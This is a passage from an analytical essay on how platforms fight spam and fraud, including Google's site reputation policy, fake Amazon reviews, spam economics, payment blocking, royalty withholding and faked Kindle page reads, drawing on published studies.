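In May 2024 Google began penalizing what it calls site reputation abuse, in which an outside company uses a trusted site's reputation to promote its own pages, such as payday-loan reviews on an educational site. That November it extended the rule to pages the site itself had helped produce. The policy brought Google into conflict with regulators.

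Search results changed quickly. In January 2025, a German search for discount codes that had listed many news sites no longer showed any of these third-party pages near the top, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025). Shoppers may have got better results, but newspapers lost a source of income. Google sees the coupon pages as spam that exploits a newspaper's good name, while publishers see them as advertising that helps pay for journalism.

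In November 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's anti-spam policy under the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to treat business users fairly. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) quotes the Commission's view that the policy appeared to affect "a common and legitimate way" for publishers to make money. Companies that breach the act can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

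Google gave way in part. Under its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), manual penalties for this offence have had no effect on searches within the European Economic Area since 30 August 2026. Google may instead separate the offending section from the rest of the site, so that it ranks independently over time. The penalties still apply elsewhere, so the same coupon page can rank differently in Paris and New York. The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) reported that the Commission welcomed the change and said it would monitor the results.

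*Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (Rijo, 2026) explains how separation differs from demotion. Suppose a coupon page deserves 20 points on its own and gets 50 more from the newspaper that hosts it. Demotion might cut its score from 70 to 5, while separation removes only the newspaper's 50 points and leaves it at 20. If the page is worthless, both hide it. If the page is useful, separation lets it keep the position it would have earned by itself, so a mistaken decision does much less harm.

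### Ranking books in a flood

A bookshop that ranks books by sales, as Amazon does, already demotes most of the flood, because a book that nobody buys sinks no matter who wrote it. The authors with 50 or more new books and no ratings on any of them probably take few sales from anybody. But sales rank does not demote generated books that people want, and these already hold many of the top places in some genres.

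Ranking can also reward frequent publishing. Amazon doesn't disclose its formula, but suppose that each launch earns a book 100 points, that the score halves every week and that shoppers notice books with more than 10 points. A book then stays visible for log₂(100 ÷ 10), or 3.3 weeks. Someone who publishes monthly is visible for about 40 weeks of the year, and someone who publishes annually for about three. If the annual publisher sold ten times as many copies at launch and earned 1,000 points, the book would stay visible only twice as long.

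The shop could make scores fade more slowly, but that would help established best-sellers. The table shows how long each author has a visible book if scores halve every week or every four weeks.

| Time for a score to halve | One ordinary book a year | One ordinary book a month | One best-seller with 100,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3 weeks | 40 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 13 weeks | All year | All year |

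If past sales fade quickly from a ranking, it favours whoever can publish most often, which language models have made easier. If they fade slowly, old successes stay on the list and leave less room for a beginner's first novel. Real books also sell between launches, which narrows the difference between fast and slow fading. The evidence that publishing often increases sales on Amazon is mostly testimony from prolific authors such as Coral Hart, who may be wrong about why their books sell.

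Google had a related problem with new pages, and its *Search quality highlights* (2012) listed "No freshness boost for low-quality content" among that April's changes. A bookshop that gives new releases an advantage could limit how many each account can promote, for example to one every three months, with a higher limit for small presses that represent several real authors. An account with 50 new titles would have to choose which to promote, though it could still sell the rest. A novelist with one book would lose nothing, and the shop would not need to know whether a model wrote any of the books.

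Demotion is much less useful against impersonation. A shop can rank a bad romance novel below thousands of others, but a shopper who searches for "Jane Friedman" wants her books, and a fake will appear near the top unless the shop can tell it from the real ones. The biographies of Joseph Lelyveld that went on sale the day he died probably had few genuine competitors to rank below.

Here the European remedy fits better than a penalty. A shop could keep an unverified book off the established author's page and out of the recommendations beside the author's other work, so the book gains nothing from the name. An honest author who is also named Jane Friedman could still sell her book, but she would have to attract her own readers.

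## Fake reviews and how platforms remove them

When shoppers judge whether a book is good, customer reviews are the main evidence on the page that doesn't come from the seller, so sellers of poor books have a reason to fake them. The trade in fake reviews is older than language models, and researchers have studied it closely on Amazon.

### How sellers buy five-star reviews

Sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, found about 23 such groups a day in 2020. The average group had 16,000 members and 568 new review requests a day, though some people and requests appeared in several groups. Facebook occasionally deleted groups, but new ones soon replaced them.

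A seller posts a photograph of a product, such as a humidifier, and an interested member replies by private message. The seller sends search words instead of a link, to avoid alerting Amazon. The member buys the humidifier at full price, waits about ten days and posts a five-star review, preferably a long one with photographs. The seller then refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, the seller also offered a cash payment, which averaged $6.24.

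Amazon sees a real payment from a real customer, so it labels the review "Verified Purchase". Sellers recruited only Americans who had reviewed products before.

The refund costs the seller less than the full price, because Amazon pays the seller for the purchase as it would for any other. He and colleagues work out how many extra sales a fake review must produce to pay for itself:

extra sales = (1 − *m* + *t* + *f* + *c*) ÷ (*m* − *c*)

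Here *m* is the share of the price left after the cost of making the product, *t* is sales tax (6.56%), *f* is PayPal's fee (2.9%) and *c* is Amazon's commission (8% or 15%). The numerator is the cost of one fake review and the denominator is the profit on one genuine sale, both as shares of the price. At 8% commission, a $25 product needs 2.4 extra sales to cover the cost of one fake review if it costs $15 to make, and 8.1 if it costs $20. Fake reviews are therefore most profitable for products that are cheap to make relative to their price.

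### What the reviews were worth

Research assistants picked about 1,500 products roughly at random from the groups between October 2019 and June 2020, then tracked their reviews and sales ranks on Amazon. Few were new or badly rated. The typical product had been on sale for five months, and the average rating was 4.4 stars.

After sellers began recruiting fake reviewers, the number of new reviews a week nearly doubled, the average rating in new reviews rose by 0.11 stars, and estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20. The gain in ratings faded within two to four weeks. Once sellers stopped recruiting, sales fell and one-star reviews became more common, apparently because buyers had expected better products. Among products that had been listed for less than 60 days when recruiting began, one-star ratings made up more than a fifth of new ratings two months after it ended.

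Sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising during these campaigns, so the extra sales might have had other causes. Amazon accidentally provided a way to check when it deleted far more reviews than usual in mid-March 2020. As a result, 74 products that had started recruiting reviewers around then gained hardly any reviews. Their sales rank got about 22% worse, while the rank of products that recruited at other times improved by about 16%. These products were older and had more reviews than the rest, so the researchers compared similar products to allow for this. The group is small, but the difference is good evidence that the reviews themselves increased sales.

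Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on products in the study. Half of the deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared, and the average delay was over 100 days. Half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less, so most sellers had already made their extra sales by then. The March purge suggests that prompt deletion would have removed much of the profit.

### Text, timing and reviewer networks

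Detection can use the text of reviews, their timing, or who wrote them. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) compared these approaches using the same Facebook data, training classifiers on 80% of the products and testing them on the rest.

| Evidence | Review buyers caught | Other products cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the reviews | 56% | 93% |
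| Timing, star ratings and other metadata | 75% | 86% |
| Reviewer network | 80% | 84% |
| Images | 34% | 79% |
| Everything combined | 83% | 88% |

The metadata classifier looks for patterns such as a long gap followed by many reviews at once. The network classifier links two products whenever the same person has reviewed both, then measures how tightly each product's neighbours are linked to one another.

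Reviewer networks are only slightly more accurate than metadata for detecting fake reviews, so the main argument for using them is that they are harder to evade. Sellers already ask reviewers to wait before posting, which makes the timing less useful for detection, and they can have a language model vary the text, but neither tactic gives them new reviewers. Nautilus' *How can we spot fake product reviews?* quotes Brett Hollenbeck, one of the researchers, as saying that many methods trained on review text don't work well because the writers have a strong financial incentive to get past Amazon's filter.

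Suppose two products have 100 reviews each. If their reviewers were chosen at random from the 6.1 million people who reviewed Amazon's home and kitchen products, only about one such pair of products in 600 would share a reviewer. If both sellers recruited from the same group of 16,000 people, nearly half of all pairs would. If sellers recruited evenly from 23 such groups with no members in common, one pair in 37 would, which is still far more than among honest products. Real shoppers are not a random selection, since people who buy one coffee machine may buy others, but the gap is large enough to allow for that.

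A seller could avoid the overlap by using a fresh account for every review, but Amazon requires reviewers to have spent at least $50 in its shop in the past year. An account that posts *n* reviews therefore adds at most $50 ÷ *n* to the cost of each. Posting more reviews per account lowers that cost but links more products together, and better language models don't remove this tradeoff.

The combined classifier flagged about 12% of the products that the researchers had not seen buying reviews. Some of those may have bought reviews in other groups, so the true false positive rate could be lower. When the researchers applied the method to 65,000 home and kitchen products, it flagged about 1,500, or 2%, according to UCLA Anderson Review. They had no confirmed list of which of these products had bought reviews, so nobody knows how many of the 1,500 were flagged wrongly.

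He, Hollenbeck and colleagues would rather demote than ban sellers suspected of buying fake reviews, partly because a seller could get a rival banned by buying fake reviews for the rival's products.

### Can anyone recognize a generated review?

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, showed 288 British adults 50 reviews of household products. Half were genuine Amazon reviews, and half came from OpenAI's o1 model, prompted to include slang and spelling mistakes. Participants classified 50.8% of the reviews correctly, about the same as guessing. They identified 36% of the generated reviews and wrongly rejected 34% of the genuine ones. They tended to distrust enthusiastic reviews and were especially likely to believe generated complaints.

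Seven language models classified the same reviews and scored between 36% and 50%. Two labeled almost every review genuine. All seven were general-purpose chatbots from early 2025, and a program trained for the task might have done better. But genuine Amazon reviews averaged about 30 words, far too short for the zero-shot detectors described earlier to be reliable.

The test shows that generated reviews can fool people, but not that anyone posts them in large numbers. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) looked for signs of such posting in 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a Danish site where people rate companies. It compared reviews from just before and just after OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices. The comparison group was reviews that Trustpilot marks as verified, meaning they are linked to a confirmed transaction.

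In the seven days after such an event, unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. New models caused most of the change, and price cuts had little effect. Lerman and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that companies were attacking competitors. The effect was modest, but Trustpilot had already removed the fakes it caught, and the method detects only changes around each event.

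I am less sure that competitors were responsible. Better chatbots also help real, angry customers write complaints. These customers often come to the site on their own, so their reviews are more likely to be unverified.

Attacking a competitor with fake reviews is cheaper on Trustpilot than on Amazon. An unverified review on Trustpilot requires no purchase, but to leave a verified one-star review on Amazon, the attacker has to buy the competitor's product, and the competitor keeps the money. Sherry He and colleagues saw Amazon sellers buy only positive reviews.

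### What a verified purchase proves

Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems need trustworthy proof of purchase. A 2014 study of hotel reviews led by Dina Mayzlin supports this. It compared TripAdvisor, where anyone could review a hotel, with Expedia, where only people who had booked could, and found signs of manipulation on TripAdvisor where nearby hotels had the most to gain from it.

Requiring proof of purchase doesn't stop fake reviews by people who buy the product and are then refunded. In the study by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 98% of the reviews that Amazon deleted had the "Verified Purchase" label, compared with 96% of those it kept.

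Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, looked for coordinated reviewers using only public data and found 92% of those they already knew sellers had recruited. Applied to Amazon reviews collected in 2023, the method placed about one in eight verified five-star reviews in a recruitment network, compared with nearly one in five of all five-star reviews, so the verified label does reduce the problem. Some reviews in these networks may be honest, since paid reviewers also buy things for themselves.

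Letting only buyers post reviews would also exclude honest reviewers, such as people who received a book as a gift or borrowed it from a library. They may have read it more carefully than someone who bought it.

### What the platforms count

Several platforms publish figures on the reviews they remove. These are the companies' own counts, and each defines a fake review for itself.

| Platform | Year | Reviews submitted | What the platform reports |
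|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2022 | Not given | More than 200 million suspected fakes blocked |
| Tripadvisor | 2024 | About 31 million | 2.7 million fakes blocked or removed |
| Trustpilot | 2024 | 61 million | 4.5 million fakes removed (7.4%) |
| Trustpilot | 2025 | Not given | 7.8 million fakes removed |
| Yelp | 2024 | 21 million | 3% removed, 18% not recommended |
| Yelp | 2025 | 22 million | 11% removed, 17% not recommended |

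The Amazon figure appears in *Risks & Benefits of LLMs & GenAI for Platform Integrity, Healthcare Diagnostics* (2025). The Trustpilot figures for 2024 come from the Italian news agency 9colonne, and those for 2025 come from BriefGlance's *Trustpilot Expands AI-Driven Review Tools to Boost Brand Visibility* (2026). Trustpilot says software caught about nine in ten of the fake reviews in both years.

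Trustpilot removed 73% more fake reviews in 2025 than in 2024. As with SpamBrain's rising totals, the increase may reflect more fake reviews being posted, better detection or stricter rules.

A rise in removed reviews can be misleading. Yelp, an American site for reviews of local businesses, nearly quadrupled the share of reviews it removed in a year, but much of the increase may come from a telephone scam and have little to do with false opinions of restaurants. When Yelp closes an account for abuse, it deletes the account's reviews. It closed 1.3 million accounts in 2025, and almost 890,000 accounts that it removed that year belonged to scammers posing as airline phone support. Yelp filtered out nearly 500,000 reviews as suspected AI text, about 2% of the total.

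Outside checks on platforms are rarer. The British consumer group Which? followed one fake reviewer to a business with 4.9 stars on Trustpilot from 974 reviews. People who had never reviewed anything else had left 91% of its five-star ratings. Trustpilot had already put a warning on the business for misleading behaviour, but the score remained.

Review companies have also begun to cooperate against fraud, as email providers do by sharing blocklists. Amazon's *The Coalition for Trusted Reviews brings industry leaders together* describes a group whose founders include Booking.com, Expedia and Glassdoor. Its members share information about new methods of fraud and the networks behind them. A paid reviewer banned from one site may therefore find it harder to start again on another.

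### The reviews Yelp hides

Yelp keeps "not recommended" reviews online behind a link at the bottom of a business's page but doesn't count them towards its star rating. In *Fake It Till You Make It* (2016), Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas used these reviews to estimate which kinds of Boston restaurants cheat. Yelp had filtered about 16% of the restaurants' reviews. Filtered reviews were more common for independent restaurants than for chains, and for restaurants with poor ratings or many close competitors. These restaurants have the most to gain from cheating, which suggests that the filter catches many fake reviews.

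The study can't show how many honest reviews the filter hides, because it treats Yelp's verdict as a sign of fraud. A satisfied customer who joins Yelp to praise a plumber looks just like a paid reviewer, since both have a new account with a single five-star review. Yelp also filters out reviews with too little detail, which doesn't make them fake. In 2025 it chose not to recommend about 3.7 million reviews. If a quarter of those were honest, it hid more than 900,000 honest reviews. That quarter is a guess, since Yelp doesn't publish an error rate.

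Business owners have long accused Yelp of hiding good reviews when they refuse to buy advertising. A federal appeals court dismissed their lawsuit in 2014, largely because it did not consider the alleged conduct extortion, so it never settled whether Yelp had done it. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, closed its own inquiry without taking action. Yelp says its software applies the same rules to every business and no employee can override it. Such a policy protects businesses from favouritism, but it also means nobody can correct the mistake when the software keeps hiding honest reviews.

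### American and British law

The FTC's rule against fake reviews took effect in October 2024. It bans reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, including AI-written reviews. It also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. A Fortune (2024) article supporting the rule from Trustpilot's point of view put the penalty for knowing violators at up to $50,000. The penalty applies to each violation, so 100 fake reviews could in theory cost a seller $5 million. Platforms are not liable simply for hosting fake reviews that other people wrote.

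The FTC could act against deception even before its new rule on fake reviews, and in 2019 it brought a case against a company that had bought Amazon reviews for a weight-loss supplement. In December 2025 it sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of the rule. The same month it cancelled its order against Rytr, whose writing tool, the agency had alleged, generated detailed false reviews for customers. The agency kept the rule against posting fake reviews but became more tolerant of tools that can write them.

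The American rule would be hard to enforce against many of the sellers in the Facebook study. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio found trademark records for about 70% of the products, and 84% of those products had sellers in China.

British law puts more responsibility on platforms, which American and British courts can reach. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews and required sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove them. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. In 2025, Google and Amazon formally promised the CMA to act against fake reviews and the businesses that buy them, which ended investigations that had begun before the act. The CMA's first cases under its new powers, opened in November 2025, concerned pricing.

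### Buying reviews for a book

Reviews already help shoppers avoid the worst AI-generated books, because shoppers who check the ratings are wary of a book that has none. To sell to them, a publisher needs reviews, and refunding buyers in exchange for reviews is much cheaper for e-books than for humidifiers.

An author who refunds a reviewer for a $2.99 e-book gets $1.79 back from Amazon as a royalty. Ignoring tax and payment fees, the fake review costs the author $1.20, so one extra sale more than pays for it. For a $25 product that costs $15 to make, a fake review costs the seller about $19.

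However, few people will write a review just for a free $2.99 e-book. If the author adds the usual $6.24 in cash, each review costs $7.44, which takes just over four extra sales to recover. Fifty reviews would cost $372, and Coral Hart's average novel may have earned about $450 at most. Bought reviews therefore suit a publisher with a few promising titles better than one with hundreds of books that hardly sell. A bulk publisher could use the same accounts for its whole catalogue, but the shop could then see the same people praising every title.

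Honest authors have reviewer networks too. Many send free advance copies to loyal readers, which Amazon allows as long as the author doesn't require a review. A romance novelist may have the same 60 fans reviewing every book within days of its release, and a network classifier could mislabel them as a paid group. The shop should look for reviewers shared by authors who have nothing else in common. If the same 60 people also praise gardening guides, puzzle books and celebrity biographies by unknown authors, they are unlikely to be fans.

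For e-books, Amazon could also check whether a reviewer had opened the book, since it already counts the pages that subscribers read. A paid reviewer can turn pages without reading them, but that takes time, especially for 60 books.

### When readers suspect AI

Some readers use reviews to warn others that a book seems AI-generated. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. A language model scored how strongly each review suggested that AI had written the book. A person then checked all the reviews it flagged and a sample of the rest.

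Only 38 of the reviews, or 4.4%, raised the suspicion. Books about generative AI had the highest rate, at 35%, but that was 13 reviews of just three titles. Gardening was next at 5.7%, and American history was lowest at 0.8%.

Two of the 38 did not mention AI. Of the other 36, seven offered no evidence and fifteen mainly pointed to the style of the prose or thin content. Another seven cited things that are easier to check, such as strange pictures or an author who didn't seem to exist.

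At least two of the 36 accusations were false, because the books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Some readers seem to use "AI-generated" to mean generic. This affects authors who write about AI the most. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13% of those for books about AI also blamed AI, compared with 4.4% of those for non-technical books. The difference may be partly because the AI categories contain more generated books. One reviewer couldn't decide whether a book was AI output, badly edited or the work of someone writing in a second language.

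The accusations didn't seem to hurt sales. Accused books had a median position of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, compared with 7 for the others. The most accused title still had 4.1 stars from 4,603 ratings, although half of its most prominent critical reviews said AI had written it. The study included only bestsellers, so it can't show whether suspicion keeps other books from becoming popular.

A shop could make readers' accusations a more reliable signal by acting only when several readers independently cite concrete evidence. Eight of the 78 books had at least two accusations, and four of those also had evidence such as generated pictures or an apparently invented author. This rule would have excluded the isolated complaints about prose style but also missed "Blake Whiting", whose customers were pleased.

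Rivals could abuse even this rule, since two people could each buy a $2.99 e-book and claim that its author doesn't exist. Staff would have to check such claims against the account records and look at any suspicious pictures themselves. If the only complaint is that the prose sounds like ChatGPT, they would have no similar evidence to check.

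## Cutting off the money

If staff confirm that a book's author doesn't exist, the shop can remove the book, but the publisher can upload another within minutes. Refusing to pay the publisher does more lasting damage. Email defenders adopted this approach only after researchers had measured what spammers earn and traced how the money reaches them.

### What 350 million messages earned

In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured how many people buy from spam, without the researchers sending any spam of their own. They studied Storm, a botnet, or network of hijacked computers under one operator's control. Storm's ordinary machines got their orders through other infected machines that acted as relays. The researchers deliberately infected eight of their own computers, which became relays.

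Each order contained a message template, a list of recipients and the links to insert. The researchers replaced the links with ones to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy and passed the order on. The same people got the same spam, but anyone who clicked reached the copy. Visitors could fill a shopping cart, but clicking "Checkout" led to an error page. The researchers counted that click as a sale. They also had to exclude security companies' programs, which made 87% of the requests to the pharmacy site.

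The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in the spring of 2008.

| Stage | Number | Compared with the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Messages ordered | 347,590,389 | |
| Messages that mail servers accepted | About 82.7 million | 24% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 1 in 7,900 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 1 in 376 |

Many of the losses at the first stage came from blocklists and dead addresses. Losses at the next stage came from spam folders and uninterested readers, but the researchers could tell these apart only for their own test accounts. Gmail let about one in 15,000 pharmacy messages into the inbox, and Hotmail let in none.

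The 28 orders totaled $2,731.88. The researchers' relays handled about 1.5% of Storm's machines, so the whole botnet was probably selling about $7,000 worth of drugs a day, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was active. A year of continuous sending at the higher rate would bring in about $3.5 million.

That estimate is rough because it rests on only 28 sales, and chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about $2.3 million to $5.1 million. Some of the buyers might have changed their minds or had their cards refused, which would make the true figure lower, while repeat customers would make it higher.

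Storm's sales rate left little money for sending costs. The average order was worth about $98, and a spammer typically kept up to half, or $49. At one sale per 12.4 million messages, that came to at most about $4 per million messages. Commercial spam services charged nearly $80 per million, so a spammer who hired one would have needed a sale for every 610,000 messages to break even, 20 times Storm's rate.

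Storm's owners therefore probably sent the pharmacy spam themselves, using machines that cost them almost nothing. The researchers estimated that the owners' main expense was the wages of two or three good programmers, and concluded that spammers with such thin margins would be vulnerable to new defences. That is true of anyone paying for delivery, but if Storm's owners kept half of $3.5 million and paid three programmers $100,000 each, they could have lost four-fifths of their income and still covered the wages.

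### Three banks

Many of the same researchers then looked for the weakest point in the spam business. *Click Trajectories*, by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, traced spam from the message to the goods that arrived in the post.

One spam email from October 2010 shows how many companies a single sale involved. A botnet called Grum delivered the email, which advertised Viagra. Its link used a domain name sold by a Russian registrar and led to a web server in Brazil. The shop there belonged to a Russian affiliate program, which supplied the website, took the orders and paid spammers a commission for each customer. The payment page ran on a server in Turkey, and the customer's money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. Ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai, India.

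The researchers collected almost a billion links from three months of spam and matched them to 45 affiliate programs selling drugs, counterfeit watches and pirated software. They tried to place 120 orders, using prepaid Visa cards from a company that could tell them which bank received each payment. Banks authorized 76 of the payments and completed 56, and 49 of the orders arrived. Only 13 banks handled the 76 authorized payments.

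| Supplier | How concentrated it was | What a replacement took |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registrar | One Russian company had almost 40% of the domains | As little as $1 for a new name |
| Web host | The largest served just over 10% of the sites | Little money, with thousands of hosts to choose from |
| Merchant's bank | Three banks handled over 95% of the goods | Days or weeks, plus set-up fees |

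The 95% figure is weighted by how much spam advertised each program. It rests on the assumption that all of a program's sites used the same bank, which the purchases mostly confirmed. The study did not cover gambling or pornography, which were also common in spam. Four months of further purchases turned up only one new bank, so sellers evidently had few others to use.

Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card-issuing banks refuse certain online payments to blacklisted banks. In a comment on *Spam as a Business* (Schneier, 2011), Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, argued that defenders have the advantage because a test purchase reveals a seller's new bank at once, while the seller needs much longer to find another. He left open whether the card issuers had any reason to take part.

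### Complaints to Visa

The companies whose products spammers were counterfeiting had a reason to intervene. From 2010 they could buy a fake of their product, find out which bank had received the payment and complain to Visa. Visa then required the bank to act, because Visa's contracts make banks responsible for their merchants and allow fines. Some drug and software companies used the researchers' purchases in their complaints, according to Krebs on Security (2012).

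Banks commonly hold back 10% of the revenue of a seller in a risky trade for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A seller that loses its account may lose that money too, which could exceed $1 million for a large program.

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, tried to place 676 orders with 40 drug and software programs over two years, and 429 succeeded. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of these, the account involved disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what the researchers found when they next ordered from a program after one of its accounts had stopped working.

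| Next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No successful order | 18% | 21% |

Complaints forced sellers to change banks, but most found another. Overall, the share of sellers that the researchers could no longer buy from was almost the same with or without a complaint. For software, it was 38% with a complaint and 18% without, though only 16 software accounts received complaints. For drugs, it was 13% with a complaint and 18% without.

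The software trade suffered most because one company, which Savage (2013) identifies as Microsoft, pursued every major program. It targeted their accounts in November 2011 and complained again whenever a program found a new bank. Within weeks, a member of a Russian spammers' forum reported that all the software programs had closed. No drug company pursued the pharmacies as persistently, and the pharmacies were more numerous and had larger profits to defend.

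Sellers adapted in several ways:

- Two software programs stopped selling the complaining company's products and kept their banks, because only the owner of a brand could complain about it.
- Some pharmacies replaced Viagra with sildenafil, the same drug under its generic name.
- Others disguised what they sold. In 2010 almost 90% of drug payments carried the correct category code, but by mid-2012 about 70% were labeled as something else, such as groceries or cosmetics. One software program took payments through a Spanish car-rental agency.
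- Sellers tried to identify test buyers by telephoning new customers, asking for identity documents or refusing cards from particular banks.

The last tactic also led sellers to reject real customers. When one pharmacy program began asking new customers for photo ID, a spammer who worked for it complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. The tactic also makes the researchers' figures harder to interpret, since a shop that refuses a test buyer may still be serving real customers. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* reports that by 2016 the companies that processed payments for counterfeiters were sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers.

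### What a dollar of spam costs

Payment blocking looks attractive partly because spammers earn so little compared with the harm they cause, which Rao and Reiley estimated at about $100 for every dollar of revenue. The economist Joshua Gans questioned their cost estimate in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012). About $14 billion of the estimate was the value of users' time, assuming each unwanted email takes five seconds to deal with. Gans asked around and thought one second was more likely, which would reduce the $14 billion to $2.8 billion.

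Adding the $6.5 billion that Rao and Reiley guessed for anti-spam technology brings the total to $9.3 billion, or about $46 for every dollar of spam revenue, of which the technology accounts for $32. Gans's correction halves the ratio but doesn't change the conclusion that society would gain if spammers lost their income and stopped.

But providers need filters as long as any spam remains, so most of the savings come when a whole line of business closes, as pirated software did.

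Nobody has made a similar estimate for books. The ratio is probably much lower, because an unwanted email reaches a person's inbox, while an unwanted book usually ranks too low for anyone to see. Deceptive books that do sell, however, take buyers' money and draw customers away from the real author.

### How Amazon could withhold royalties

No single company could see every step of a sale made through email spam, so researchers had to buy pills to find out which bank a spammer used. Amazon, by contrast, runs the shop, takes the customer's money, pays the publisher and checks the publisher's identity, so it knows where the royalties will go before a book goes on sale.

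Amazon also has time to act, because KDP pays royalties about 60 days after the end of the month in which a book sells, an average wait of about 75 days. When Amazon closes an account, its terms let it hold royalties for another 90 days to cover refunds. If the publisher broke Amazon's content rules, Amazon can keep any unpaid royalties.

If a dishonest publisher's books sell steadily from the day the account opens, the loss depends on how quickly the shop closes the account and how long it waits to pay the publisher.

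| Account closes after | Royalties lost with a 75-day wait | Royalties lost with a 180-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | All | All |
| 100 days | 75% | All |
| 1 year | 21% | 49% |

A longer wait would be hard on honest authors. With a 180-day wait, someone who earns $30,000 a year from books would have about $8,600 more tied up at any time than they do now. A shop could reserve the longer wait for new accounts, much as email providers slow down new senders, or hold back only part of the money, as banks do with risky merchants.

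Delaying payment works well against books that exploit the news. The royalties from the Charlie Kirk biography's burst of sales were probably still unpaid when angry reviews appeared. Amazon hasn't disclosed whether the publisher received them. The delay doesn't help against books like the "Blake Whiting" histories, whose buyers didn't complain.

Recovering money after payment is much harder. Amazon can deduct royalties on refunded books from an author's later earnings, but a seller who has emptied the bank account and abandoned the name won't have any.

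Withholding payments also harms people whom a platform has not accused of anything. ChannelX's *Are you impacted by Amazon KYC with disbursements held?* (2026) collects reports from Amazon sellers who waited months for their money during identity checks. One was owed more than 20,000 and needed it to pay staff. In WritersWeekly's *Amazon KDP continues to infuriate and terminate authors*, authors complain that Amazon closed their accounts and kept their royalties. Neither page shows how common such cases are or how many complaints are justified.

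### Bank details as a link between accounts

A banned publisher who opens a new account still needs somewhere to receive royalties. Payment service providers, which issue account numbers without being banks, can make this easier, because one person could use several of them to make their accounts look unrelated.

Amazon has closed part of this route. Since 1 August 2026, it has refused to pay KDP accounts whose payment provider is outside its approved program or has not finished checking the customer's identity, according to its *Payment Service Provider Program Updates*. *Payment Service Provider Program Risk Management Controls* also requires approved providers to screen for money laundering and sanctions. Amazon requires some publishers to use an ordinary bank, and may hold their royalties and stop them from publishing until they comply.

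These rules make each extra account harder to set up, because its owner must now pass a second company's identity check as well as Amazon's. A paid relative could still pass both.

A shared bank account is also weak evidence of fraud. The author Mishaal Khan blames a KDP ban on using one personal bank account for two publishing accounts that belonged to separate legal entities. Amazon's replies looked automatic, and Khan never got a proper review of the ban. Within three days, Khan's book was on sale through IngramSpark, a rival service. A dishonest publisher can also move to a rival, but will find fewer customers there.

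### Faking page reads

Kindle Unlimited lets a publisher earn money without finding any readers. Since July 2015 Amazon has paid for pages read, but at first its devices recorded only the furthest point a reader had reached. Some publishers put a link on the first page that took readers straight to the end, and collected payment for the whole book. In 2016 Amazon limited payment to 3,000 pages per reader for each title. At the June 2025 rate of 0.43 cents a page, 3,000 pages still earn $12.90, more than a month's subscription costs.

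Publishers can also pay people or use programs to turn the pages. An $11.99 monthly subscription pays for itself after about 2,800 pages. An account used to turn 300 pages a day earns $38.70 a month, a profit of almost $27, so 100 accounts would make about $32,000 a year in profit. Free trial months increase the return.

Generated books make this fraud harder to detect. A hundred accounts that all read the same three novels would stand out, but with 1,000 cheap titles each account can read different ones. American prosecutors alleged the same method in music when they charged the musician Michael Smith in September 2024. They said he used thousands of automated accounts to stream hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, playing each too few times to attract attention, and collected more than $10 million.

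Amazon can look for accounts that never pause, share a payment card, or read the same group of unrelated authors. It can then subtract the fake page reads before it pays, so the delay is useful here too. However, fraudsters can have their accounts read honest authors' books as camouflage, and an author who buys advertising may not know that the advertiser uses such accounts. Authors cannot see who reads their books, so they cannot prove they were uninvolved. It would be safer for Amazon to remove suspicious page reads first, and to close a publisher's account only when it has evidence that the publisher arranged them.

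### Whose money is at risk

Amazon has less reason to stop some kinds of abuse than others, because it takes a share of every sale.

| Abuse | Who pays for it | What Amazon gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Faked page reads | Amazon, and perhaps other authors in the program | A subscription worth less than the royalties |
| A book under a stolen name | The buyer and the real author | Its share of the price |
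| A popular generated novel | Other novelists | Its share of the price |

If the eight titles that brought in $1.7 million in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study all sold at the 70% royalty rate, Amazon kept about $500,000. The many titles that never sell earn Amazon nothing and still cost money to check, so the two-title weekly cap costs it little income. Amazon has the least financial incentive to act against deceptive books that people buy.

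Gans made a similar point about spam. Companies that sell spam protection profit from spam, and large email providers benefit because their better filters attract customers. He concluded that the providers probably have no reason to fight spam beyond what their users want.

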